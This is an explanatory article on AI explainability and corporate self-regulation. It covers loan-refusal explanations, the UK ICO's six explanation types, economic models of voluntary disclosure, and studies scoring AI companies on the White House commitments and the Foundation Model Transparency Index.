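# Self-regulation by technology companies and the demand that they explain their AI decisions

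## What does it mean for a company to explain its AI?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. The people affected, regulators and the wider public often ask the companies behind these systems to explain what the systems do and why. The demand covers explanations owed to one person, such as why a bank turned down a customer, and to the public, such as a report on the dangers of a new model. The law requires some of these explanations. For the rest, the public relies on self-regulation, meaning rules that companies write, monitor and enforce themselves, individually or through a body they run.

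### A refused loan

Suppose a bank lets software decide on loans. A customer applies online, and the bank turns her down within seconds. She has a steady job and has never missed a payment, so she asks why.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, built a small working version of this situation to question legal experts about it. They trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many simple decision trees, on German credit records. The model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank in the scenario lends only if the score is below 0.5. The model was right on 81.5% of test cases. It marks some people as high-risk who would have repaid, so State and colleagues showed the experts two customers, one refused rightly and one refused wrongly. If the bank gives no explanation, neither customer can tell whether the model was right about her.

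A loan applicant may not know that software made the decision. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), only 24% of 3,513 UK residents had heard of AI tools that assess how likely a person is to repay a loan. 61% said that information on how AI systems reached decisions about them would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 65% said that procedures for appeal would.

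Another company may understand the model better than the bank does. The provider of an AI system is the company that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both, but one that buys the software is only the deployer. It knows the customer and issues the refusal, while the vendor knows how the model came to weigh savings against length of employment. The customer has no contract with the vendor and may never learn its name.

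### Who asks, and for what

The applicant wants a decision explanation, an account of why the system produced this result about her. She can use it in two ways. If the reasons look wrong she can contest the decision, and if they look sound she can change something and apply again. An answer therefore has to be about her case. "Your score was 0.58 and our limit is 0.5; the 48-month term and your lack of savings counted most against you" would do, because she can check it. Perhaps she does have savings, in an account the bank overlooked. Perhaps a 24-month loan would have gone through, in which case the bank could have told her so. (A statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way is a counterfactual explanation.)

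In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software had refused credit cards to several people with good credit (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The authority's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* describes the company's replies as so general that the applicants could not understand why they had been refused. They needed to know which factors had decided their own case in order to use their rights to have a human review the decision, to state their own view or to contest the result. State and colleagues likewise assume that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out what she is contesting.

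Regulators and researchers ask for a system disclosure, which is published information about how the company built and tested the system and where its limits lie. They need it because a letter to one customer can't show whether the system refuses women, or people from one part of town, more often than others with the same finances. A regulator uses the disclosure to look for unlawful patterns, a researcher to compare systems, and a bank to decide whose software to buy. The disclosure would be adequate if it gave the source of the training data, the target the model learned to predict, the error rates for different groups of people, and the uses for which the system is unfit. A letter could leave out all of this even if it correctly listed every factor in an applicant's score. For example, it might not mention that the data for State and colleagues' model come from a standard research collection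 of loans made between 1973 and 1975, with far more bad loans than a bank would normally hold.

Developers usually make system disclosures in a model card, a document they publish with a model to report its abilities, tests, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2018. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often publish a longer version called a system card.

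When an AI system fails, the public needs an incident account, which states what went wrong, why, and what the company changed. Suppose that after a software update the bank's system reads every blank income field as zero, and for three weeks it refuses thousands of people who left the field empty. Each of them could receive a decision explanation ("insufficient income") that accurately reports the computation but doesn't help them. The model card doesn't mention the fault either, because the developer wrote it before the update. Customers read an incident account to learn whether the fault affected them, and other banks with the same software read it to avoid the same fault. A useful account gives the dates, the number of people affected, the cause, and the remedy for those already refused, nearly all of which is missing from an apology with a promise to do better.

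### The UK regulator's six types

The most detailed official attempt to classify explanations comes from Britain. In 2017 an independent review of the country's AI industry recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The draft, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), offers good practice and is not a statutory code. It starts from the principle that if people would have expected an explanation from a human making a decision, they should still expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system that replaces that human.

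The current version, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation. The right-hand column below applies each to the loan, with invented details.

| Type | What it covers | What the bank might tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | "The long term and your lack of savings pushed your score over our limit." |
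| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who will review a decision | "A vendor built the model, our credit team runs it, and this office will look at your case again." |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | "We used your application form, a year of account history and a credit agency's file." |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether this person had equal treatment | "Someone of another ethnicity with your finances would have had the same result." |
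| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | "In testing the model judged about four cases in five correctly." |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | "A refusal will not affect your current account, and you may reapply in three months." |

For all six types of explanation, the ICO separates process from outcome. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation governed the system well from design to use, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies one particular result. For fairness, the bank would explain the process by describing its tests for bias before launch, and the outcome by comparing the applicant with a similar one. Jisc, a UK body that provides digital services to universities, welcomed the six types as the draft's main contribution and pointed out that some of these explanations come before any processing and concern the whole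 system. Such explanations are close to system disclosure, even though the ICO wrote mainly with the affected individual in mind.

The ICO says less about incidents. Its closest discussion is under reliability, where it observes that people may want to know why a system failed and whether the failure affected the decision about them. That explanation would go privately to one customer, and the ICO's scheme does not include a public account of the fault.

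The ICO does not expect every applicant to receive all six types of explanation. What to provide depends on the context and the audience. A child, a bank employee who has to pass the reasons on, and an auditor need different amounts of detail. But under the ICO's *The principles to follow*, anything the organisation does provide should at least be truthful and meaningful, suitably presented, and on time.

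### Reasons for the customer or records for the expert

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, thought it "probably not reasonable" to demand that an AI system explain every decision in detail. He thought it more important that companies document the kind of data they used, where it came from, how they trained the system on it and what objective they trained it to meet. An expert could then read the record and either pass the system or point to a possible bias and name a test to run. Bengio was giving evidence on 30 April 2019 to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which published it as *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019). When a member asked whether regulators need to see what happens inside companies before they can enforce anything, he agreed, using insurers as his example, and accepted that the companies might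 want some secrecy.

His reason was that bias can enter a system indirectly. Even if an insurer leaves race out of its data, the system can infer it from the neighbourhood where a customer lives. A customer who learned that her address had raised her premium might see nothing odd in that, but an expert who knew the data and the system's objective would know to check whether address was standing in for race.

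Bengio called these models "a complex box" rather than a black one, because humans design how they learn and anyone with access can read every number inside. The hard part, he said, is working out what all the numbers mean together. He also told the committee that it is very easy to find which inputs mattered most in a particular case. So his objection to explaining every decision is more about what one can sensibly require of companies than about what is technically possible. But the documentation he wants would go to an expert, and the loan applicant would still not have her reason.

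Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics who testified at the same session, doubted that either kind of transparency was enough. He argued that someone has to be accountable for what the system does, and that there must be a way to appeal and an outside party to settle disputes.

### From promise to legal duty

Political scientists disagree about what regulation is. In *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science*, Thomann (2017) traces definitions ranging from government intervention to almost any mechanism of social control, including self-regulation, and sorts them by what is regulated, who regulates, and how. Arrangements for making companies explain their AI can be placed on a scale according to who regulates and how.

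The least binding form of self-regulation is a single firm's promise, such as the bank's announcement on its website that it will explain every refusal within ten days. A public promise like this is called a voluntary commitment. It carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it, though a false promise may still violate consumer law. The bank wrote the rule, checks its own compliance, and can withdraw the promise. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* gives Microsoft's responsible AI principles as an example. Meta's Oversight Board was also set up by one company, but people outside Meta review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

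Companies can also regulate themselves through an industry code. For example, several banks could agree on a common standard for refusal letters, and a bank that ignored it would risk embarrassment or expulsion from the group. AI companies have formed associations that could adopt such codes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute mentions the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose founders include Amazon and IBM, and a body for frontier developers that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded.

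An industry body can also work under a regulator, an arrangement often called co-regulation. The body writes the detailed rules and polices its members, while a public authority approves the rules and can intervene. In the United States, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, disciplines stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

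The legal duty is at the strict end of the scale. Legislators write it, and an authority or a court can punish a breach even if the company never agreed to the rule. The Hamburg fine was for breaching such a duty.

Real arrangements often have features of two of these positions. In *"Soft" Governance in AI Development*, the Global Network Initiative cites Singapore's AI Verify, a state-provided set of testing tools that companies may decline to use, and the European Union's code of practice for AI, which is voluntary but complements a binding law, the AI Act. Wagner told the Canadian committee that ethical frameworks and binding rules can usefully coexist, as long as the frameworks do not replace the law.

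### Where the demand came from

American lenders had to give reasons long before anyone applied machine learning to credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required lenders who rejected someone because of a credit report to say so and to name the agency that supplied the report. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to fight discrimination in lending, and amended it two years later to give rejected applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons. Having to write down their reasons makes it harder for lenders to reject people for illegal ones, and it tells applicants what to fix.

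European law arrived at the same demand through the protection of personal data. France's data protection act of 1978 let people learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing used against them, and a European directive of 1995 gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. It mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in its recitals, the non-binding preamble, and State and colleagues describe the long academic dispute over whether the regulation creates a right to explanation. Lui, Lamb and Durodola, in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, want Parliament to settle the matter for credit by statute. They argue that borrowers distrust both financial firms and algorithms, and that the consent a borrower gives beforehand is incomplete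 when the algorithm is opaque.

Technology companies began using the language of explanation themselves in 2016, when several of the largest founded the Partnership on AI. By the end of 2018, Google, Microsoft and IBM had each published principles that included transparency or explanation. Google's principles, published in June 2018, promised AI systems that would give people relevant explanations and opportunities for feedback and appeal.

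## Why might explanation be left to the companies?

Google published its AI principles in 2018 without any law requiring it to. People who want explanation to stay voluntary argue that a company knows its own system better than any official does, and that technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite the rules. They say forced disclosure gives away trade secrets and teaches people how to cheat the system. They also expect customers to punish a company that keeps quiet, which would make a law unnecessary. Economists worked out that last claim in detail in the early 1980s, and simple arithmetic can show when it holds.

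### Knowledge, speed and secrets

Few companies defend pure self-regulation in writing. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated position paper from before the current debate, calls self-regulation "vital" but not enough. Google proposes that the deployer assess a system's risks before launch, because only the deployer knows what the system is for, and show regulators the assessment on request. In Google's view, the provider of a general-purpose system can't make this assessment because it can't verify how its customers use the product. That weakens the claim that companies know their systems best. In the loan example, the bank and the vendor may each know too little to explain a refusal alone.

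Google prefers voluntary international standards, which it says can be "flexible and nimble in a way that static regulation cannot." A rule requiring lenders to list the variables in their scoring formula would indeed be of little use for a language model that reads a customer's bank statements. But the US requirement that lenders give rejected borrowers specific reasons dates from the 1970s and still applies to machine-learned scores. It has lasted because it specifies what the applicant must receive and leaves the method to the lender.

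Google's worry about secrets mostly concerns source code. Outsiders may learn little from published code about why a system made a decision, while publishing it exposes the company's intellectual property and makes the system easier to abuse. Search engines are the usual example. When site owners knew which keywords raised a page's rank, they filled their pages with hidden text. The risk of abuse is a good reason to keep a ranking formula private, but a poor reason to refuse to tell a loan applicant that her 48-month term counted against her. If she asks for a 24-month loan instead, she hasn't tricked the bank, because the shorter loan may really be safer.

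### Judging companies by results

In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, New and Castro (2018) argue against compulsory explanation. Their main objection is that such rules would lead organisations to use less AI and so lose its benefits. An employer doesn't have to send every rejected applicant a review of her résumé, and a taxi driver doesn't have to report why he drove past someone, although research has found racial bias in both hiring and taxi service. If the law requires explanations only for decisions made by software, a company can avoid the duty by handing the decision back to a person. New and Castro think that a decision important enough to need an explanation needs one whether a person or software makes it.

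New and Castro also doubt that outsiders would learn much. After Reddit disclosed part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease substantially better than other methods, but its developers did not know how. New and Castro argue that requiring explanations for systems like this would in effect require people to use less accurate ones.

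They would instead hold the deployer accountable for the system's results. The deployer would have to be able to verify that the system works as intended and to find and correct harm, but it could choose how. A bank might test for bias, or send a suspicious payment to a human when the software is only 80% confident of fraud. If the system broke the law and did significant harm, the regulator would ask whether the deployer had such controls and took them seriously. Penalties would be heavier for careless companies, and a company that had acted responsibly might face none.

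This approach relies on companies wanting to find their own errors. New and Castro point out that a bank loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid. But while the bank finds out when a borrower defaults, it doesn't find out when someone it refused would have repaid, because that person goes elsewhere and the loss never appears in its accounts. If a bank wrongly refused a customer, as State and colleagues' model did, it would lose money without anyone there noticing.

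New and Castro accept that the incentive sometimes fails. A court system loses little when software wrongly denies someone parole. A jobs website might target its adverts by postcode without realising that this in effect targets them by race, and they concede that the site has no strong profit motive to check. They would accept compulsory openness for software that influences sentencing. Although they oppose a general duty to explain, they would not leave it to lenders to decide whether to explain a refused loan. They say that a lender who cannot explain why its algorithm refused someone credit is breaking American law.

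Another problem with judging by results is that somebody has to notice them. The applicants in Hamburg could not tell from the company's vague replies whether they had anything to contest. A regulator who waits for harm to come to light depends heavily on complaints, and people rarely complain about errors they can't see.

### A disputed rental fee

In *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2024) describes such an error. He rented a car from Avis, returned it to the same airport, and found that Avis had charged him a one-way fee of more than 150% of the rental price. Avis rejected his appeal, and its agent could not explain why. American Express eventually got him the money back. Fowler suspects the fault lay in ordinary software rather than AI, and he blames the company's refusal to explain. If someone at Avis had been required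 to justify the fee, they would probably have found the mistake before it cost the company more than the fee itself.

Fowler concluded that decisions made by software must be explainable, especially when someone disputes them. He didn't want sellers to fully justify the price of every hotel room, but he thought they should have to explain why a customer's friend consistently sees different prices for the same goods. He also thought that a person who decides on a computer's advice should be able to give reasons that don't depend on the advice. Most AI tools could not provide this kind of explanation when he wrote, so he thought it reasonable to restrict their use until they could. The restriction would also give developers a reason to improve them.

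New and Castro would agree with Fowler about hotel rooms, but they would normally keep an accurate model that nobody can explain, and he would restrict it. Explaining only disputed decisions would take much less staff time than explaining all of them. But a company can't know in advance which decisions people will dispute, so it would have to choose a system whose decisions can all be explained. Fowler's rule would therefore exclude some of the models that New and Castro want to protect.

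### What the companies asked for in 2026

By 2026 most of the largest AI developers were asking for some form of regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them. Microsoft's statement is from 2023 and may no longer be its view.

| Company | Who should check a powerful model before release | Audits and disclosure |
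|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | The most extensive transparency proposals of the five; assessors possibly assigned at random; 15 days to report stolen model weights |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre, built up as the main testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting in every state law |
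| Google | The developer certifies its own model to a new body, which industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first mainly of whether the company followed its own stated process |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of the licence; annual transparency reports |
| Meta | No review before release; the government gets partly trained models and technical staff during training | No mention of outside audits, and little on transparency reports |

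Only Meta comes close to asking that disclosure stay voluntary, arguing that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. The other four accept some outside check, though they would give the checker very different powers. Under Google's plan, the company would still write the process that the auditor first judges it against.

These are statements of what companies want, and a large developer may readily support rules that it already meets but a smaller rival can't afford to. Pielemeier and colleagues note that some competitors have objected. The proposals they list are mainly about powerful models and what developers owe to governments and the public, and none covers a case like that of a borrower who was refused a loan.

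### Does silence give a company away?

Even if the law required no disclosure, customers might suspect the worst of a company that hid its test results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that under certain conditions this suspicion is enough to make sellers reveal everything.

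Grossman explains the idea with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this and prints the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If both are right about real markets, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

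Suppose companies sell AI systems whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no company publishes its score, buyers expect the average and pay 50. The companies above 50 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the silent companies lie between 0 and 50 and pay them 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 publish too. The price of a silent company's product falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. In general, if the companies below some score *t* are silent, buyers pay them *t*/2, while a company at *t* would get *t* by publishing. The two amounts are equal only when *t* is 0.

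The outcome changes if publishing costs something. With a cost of 10, a company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing, which leaves it *t* − 10, and staying silent, which brings it *t*/2. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20. The bottom fifth of companies stay silent, buyers pay each of them 10, and the unravelling stops there. If the cost doubles, the silent share doubles too, and at a cost of 50 or more, practically every company does better by staying silent.

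For an AI company, the costs of disclosure include the lost trade secrets and the gaming that defenders of voluntary disclosure warn about. If these costs are as high as the defenders say, the theory predicts that many companies will keep quiet. If they are low, silence may well unravel, but a legal duty to disclose wouldn't cost much either. The defenders could reply that some silence is efficient, because a compulsory rule would make the bottom fifth spend 10 each to prove scores between 0 and 20, when buyers already know roughly how bad they are. That is a fair answer for apples, but it is less convincing for a system whose failures harm people who never bought it, because those people may need to know just how bad the worst systems are.

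### Claims that nobody can check

The proofs apply only to statements that someone can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman excludes a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can settle what "best" means. Anyone with access to an AI company's model can verify some of the company's claims by rerunning a public test and comparing the scores. Many other claims are as hard to settle as the doctor's, for example that a company takes fairness seriously or reviewed a model thoroughly before release. Explanations of decisions are hard to check too. An applicant who reads that her lack of savings counted most against her can check whether she has savings, but not how the model weighed them. When a company can make an empty claim as easily as a true one, buyers learn little from either, and the company has less to fear from saying nothing.

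Voluntary disclosure has worked in some markets. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) cite the Chicago Board of Trade, which set up a wheat-grading system in 1848, and a bureau that fire insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. The bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories, let makers of safe devices distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. In both cases someone other than the individual seller set the standard or did the testing, which gave buyers much more assurance than they get when a company publishes its own tests of its own model.

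Grossman's second solution for quality that buyers can't verify is for the seller to offer a warranty against something they can see, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will assume that a seller who offers only a partial warranty has something to hide. New and Castro's accountability for results is a similar idea. It suits failures that everyone notices, like a crash, but a wrongful refusal of credit looks the same as a rightful one to the person refused, so a warranty has no visible breakdown to cover. Grossman also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. Whether an AI system fails depends partly on how the deployer uses it, and a vendor who can't observe that use would hesitate to guarantee the result.

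### Companies that may not know

A buyer can read silence as bad news only if he is sure that the seller has some news. Milgrom admits that his proof needs buyers who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme assumption. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. One explanation later economists took from him is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information at all, so they can't tell a manager who has nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news.

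Suppose that publishing is free again, but a quarter of the companies in the example have never tested their systems and can't prove that they haven't. Suppose also that these companies are no better or worse than the rest. Tested companies with scores below about 33 now stay silent. They make up another quarter of the market, so half of all companies are silent. The untested companies are worth 50 on average, while the tested ones that stay silent have scores averaging about 17. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart and pay about 33 for either, so a company with a score of 33 gains nothing by publishing it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches the same conclusion in general terms, finding that unravelling stops working when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows.

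This condition is a serious problem for AI. A developer that reports no evidence of a dangerous ability may have searched for months or hardly at all. In New and Castro's example, the company running a jobs website doesn't know that its adverts favour one race, but a company that did know could also say that it didn't. Publishing methods along with results removes some of the doubt, but readers still can't see any tests the company ran and left out.

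### Readers who give the benefit of the doubt

Unravelling also requires readers to draw the harshest conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or hide it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

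The senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not suspicious enough of the hidden numbers. Hiding low numbers was a sensible response to the receivers' trust, which the senders judged accurately on average. Senders who expected higher guesses hid more.

Even a minority of trusting buyers can make silence worthwhile for some companies. In the earlier example of companies between 0 and 100, with free publication and every company tested, a quarter of buyers might take silence to mean average quality and be willing to pay 50. The rest correctly work out the average of the silent companies, *t*/2. If the price reflects both groups in proportion, a silent company receives 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × *t*/2, which equals *t* when *t* is 20. The bottom fifth therefore keep quiet, just as they did when publishing cost 10. If half of buyers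 are trusting, the bottom third keep quiet. In their review of markets from healthcare to finance, Dranove and Jin found that unravelling often does not happen in practice.

The audiences for AI explanations probably differ mainly in how much feedback they get. A bank that buys scoring software year after year can learn which vendors' silences were bad signs, and it can require answers in the contract. A person who applies for a few loans in her life learns almost nothing of the kind and, like most people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, may not know that such software exists. Her suspicion also wouldn't directly reduce the vendor's sales, because the bank is its customer, whereas in the models of the 1980s the person who draws a conclusion from silence is also the buyer.

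Even a suspicious reader has time for only some of what a company could disclose. Milgrom considers a salesman who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable few, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer runs forty safety tests and its customers will read only five of the results, it can truthfully report the five best and leave customers knowing very little about the other thirty-five.

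### Reasons not to look

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that a law requiring companies to publish what they find can discourage them from testing their products. In the paper's model, sellers test and disclose what they learn when they are free to keep the results secret, but choose not to test when they must disclose.

In the example, buyers under voluntary disclosure assume that a silent company has tested its product and disliked the result, so the company may as well test and publish. Under a duty to publish all results, buyers can infer that a law-abiding company that publishes nothing has no results, so they pay the average price of 50. A test would give the product a score between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. If the test costs 1, the company can expect to end up with 49, so it does better by not testing.

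A bank that had to publish its refusal rates by ethnic group might stop recording ethnicity. A developer that had to report every sign of a dangerous ability might run fewer tests for one. These possibilities are only a weak argument for leaving disclosure to companies, because the result for voluntary disclosure depends on suspicious buyers, who were scarce in the laboratory. If every buyer is trusting and pays 50 when no score is published, a company with no duty to disclose will still find a cheap test worthwhile, but it will publish only a score above 50 and hide anything lower from the public.

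Legislators can avoid the problem by requiring companies to run the test as well as publish the result. American carmakers, for example, have to measure their cars' fuel economy and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, so they can't claim not to know them. A law could likewise require banks to test for unequal refusal rates, since the groups and the outcome are easy to define. Legislators would find it much harder to list the tests a frontier model needs, because its worst abilities may be ones that nobody has yet thought to test.

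## Have AI companies kept their promises to disclose?

Researchers have checked several times since 2021 whether AI companies kept their promises, mostly by looking for published evidence. How well the companies did depends a good deal on what the researchers counted as evidence.

### Early pledges

By early 2021, 24 companies that developed their own AI had pledged to follow ethical principles, either on their websites or by joining the Partnership on AI. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) searched the web for evidence that they had put these principles into practice. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, chiefly by writing new software tools and releasing the code. De Laat concluded that the charge of "ethics washing", or adopting the appearance of ethics out of self-interest, did not apply to those three. About ten companies had also said publicly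 that AI needed government regulation as well as self-regulation, mostly for high-risk uses. De Laat searched in English, left out Chinese companies, and could find only what companies had chosen to publish.

Nineteen of the companies had written their own principles, and 18 of the 19 mentioned transparency or explainability. De Laat noted that a company using these words might mean that it would clarify how its model makes predictions, list the features that mattered in one prediction, or give counterfactual explanations. Such a pledge was so loose that a lender could have claimed to keep it while sending the vague replies that led to the fine in Hamburg.

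Later studies replaced general principles with lists of yes-or-no questions about system disclosure and safety practices. The lists barely cover whether anyone explained a decision to the person it affected.

### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies followed through.

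In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping to the original wording. For example, one commitment to empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children became four indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team accepted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

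The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
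| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 reported abilities, 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 2 showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, 2 had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | 35% | 2 covered all the risks named in the commitment |
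| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for the commitment to protect weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the results table.

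### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had done what the indicator describes. The company may still have done it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights.

Wang and colleagues still consider the lack of disclosure a flaw. The companies made these promises publicly, and one stated aim was to earn the public's trust, which is hard to do if nobody can find out whether a company kept its word. They also point out that at least one company had published evidence for every indicator of weight security, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves. This is a fair criticism of how the White House designed the commitments, but it doesn't mean that the companies broke 47% of their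 promises.

A score of zero on public reporting comes closer to a broken promise, because here the companies did promise to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 might argue that the commitment didn't yet apply to them. The July 2023 version covers only models more powerful than any released at the time, and the September version covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

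High scores can also mislead. The 92% for marking AI-made content includes companies that had nothing to mark, although the eight that do make audio or images averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps without deducting points for conduct that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers observe that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

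Some companies graded themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers were looking for information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both arguments. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to what it has done, so that readers at least know what to check.

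### A lower transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than companies have promised to disclose. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have used it to score developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can serve as the basis for many products. The scores are based on which of 100 pieces of information developers disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, so the two sets of scores aren't fully independent.

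The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports for the researchers. For Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public documents, with the help of an AI agent whose findings they checked. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into the index.

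Companies disclosed least about their training data, averaging 15% of the points for matters such as its size, languages and subjects. They averaged 25% for how people use the models and 26% for the computing power behind them. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies may regard computing power as a competitive advantage. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high score is due to test questions appearing in the training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results at release.

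The average in 2024 was 58. The researchers then changed both the questions and the way they collected the answers, so the lower average a year later may not mean that companies became much more secretive.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Who wrote the reports | The 100 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers | Original set |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies | Same set |
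| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to write reports, which disclosed new information on an average of almost 17 indicators each. For 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any clear description of its model's capabilities, however broad, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Nobody knows how much of the 17-point fall would remain if the indicators had stayed the same.

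Some of the fall is certainly real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, 74% of companies agreed to write a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but Mistral had written its own report in 2024 and left the work to the researchers in 2025. Meta wrote its own report in both years and still lost 29 points.

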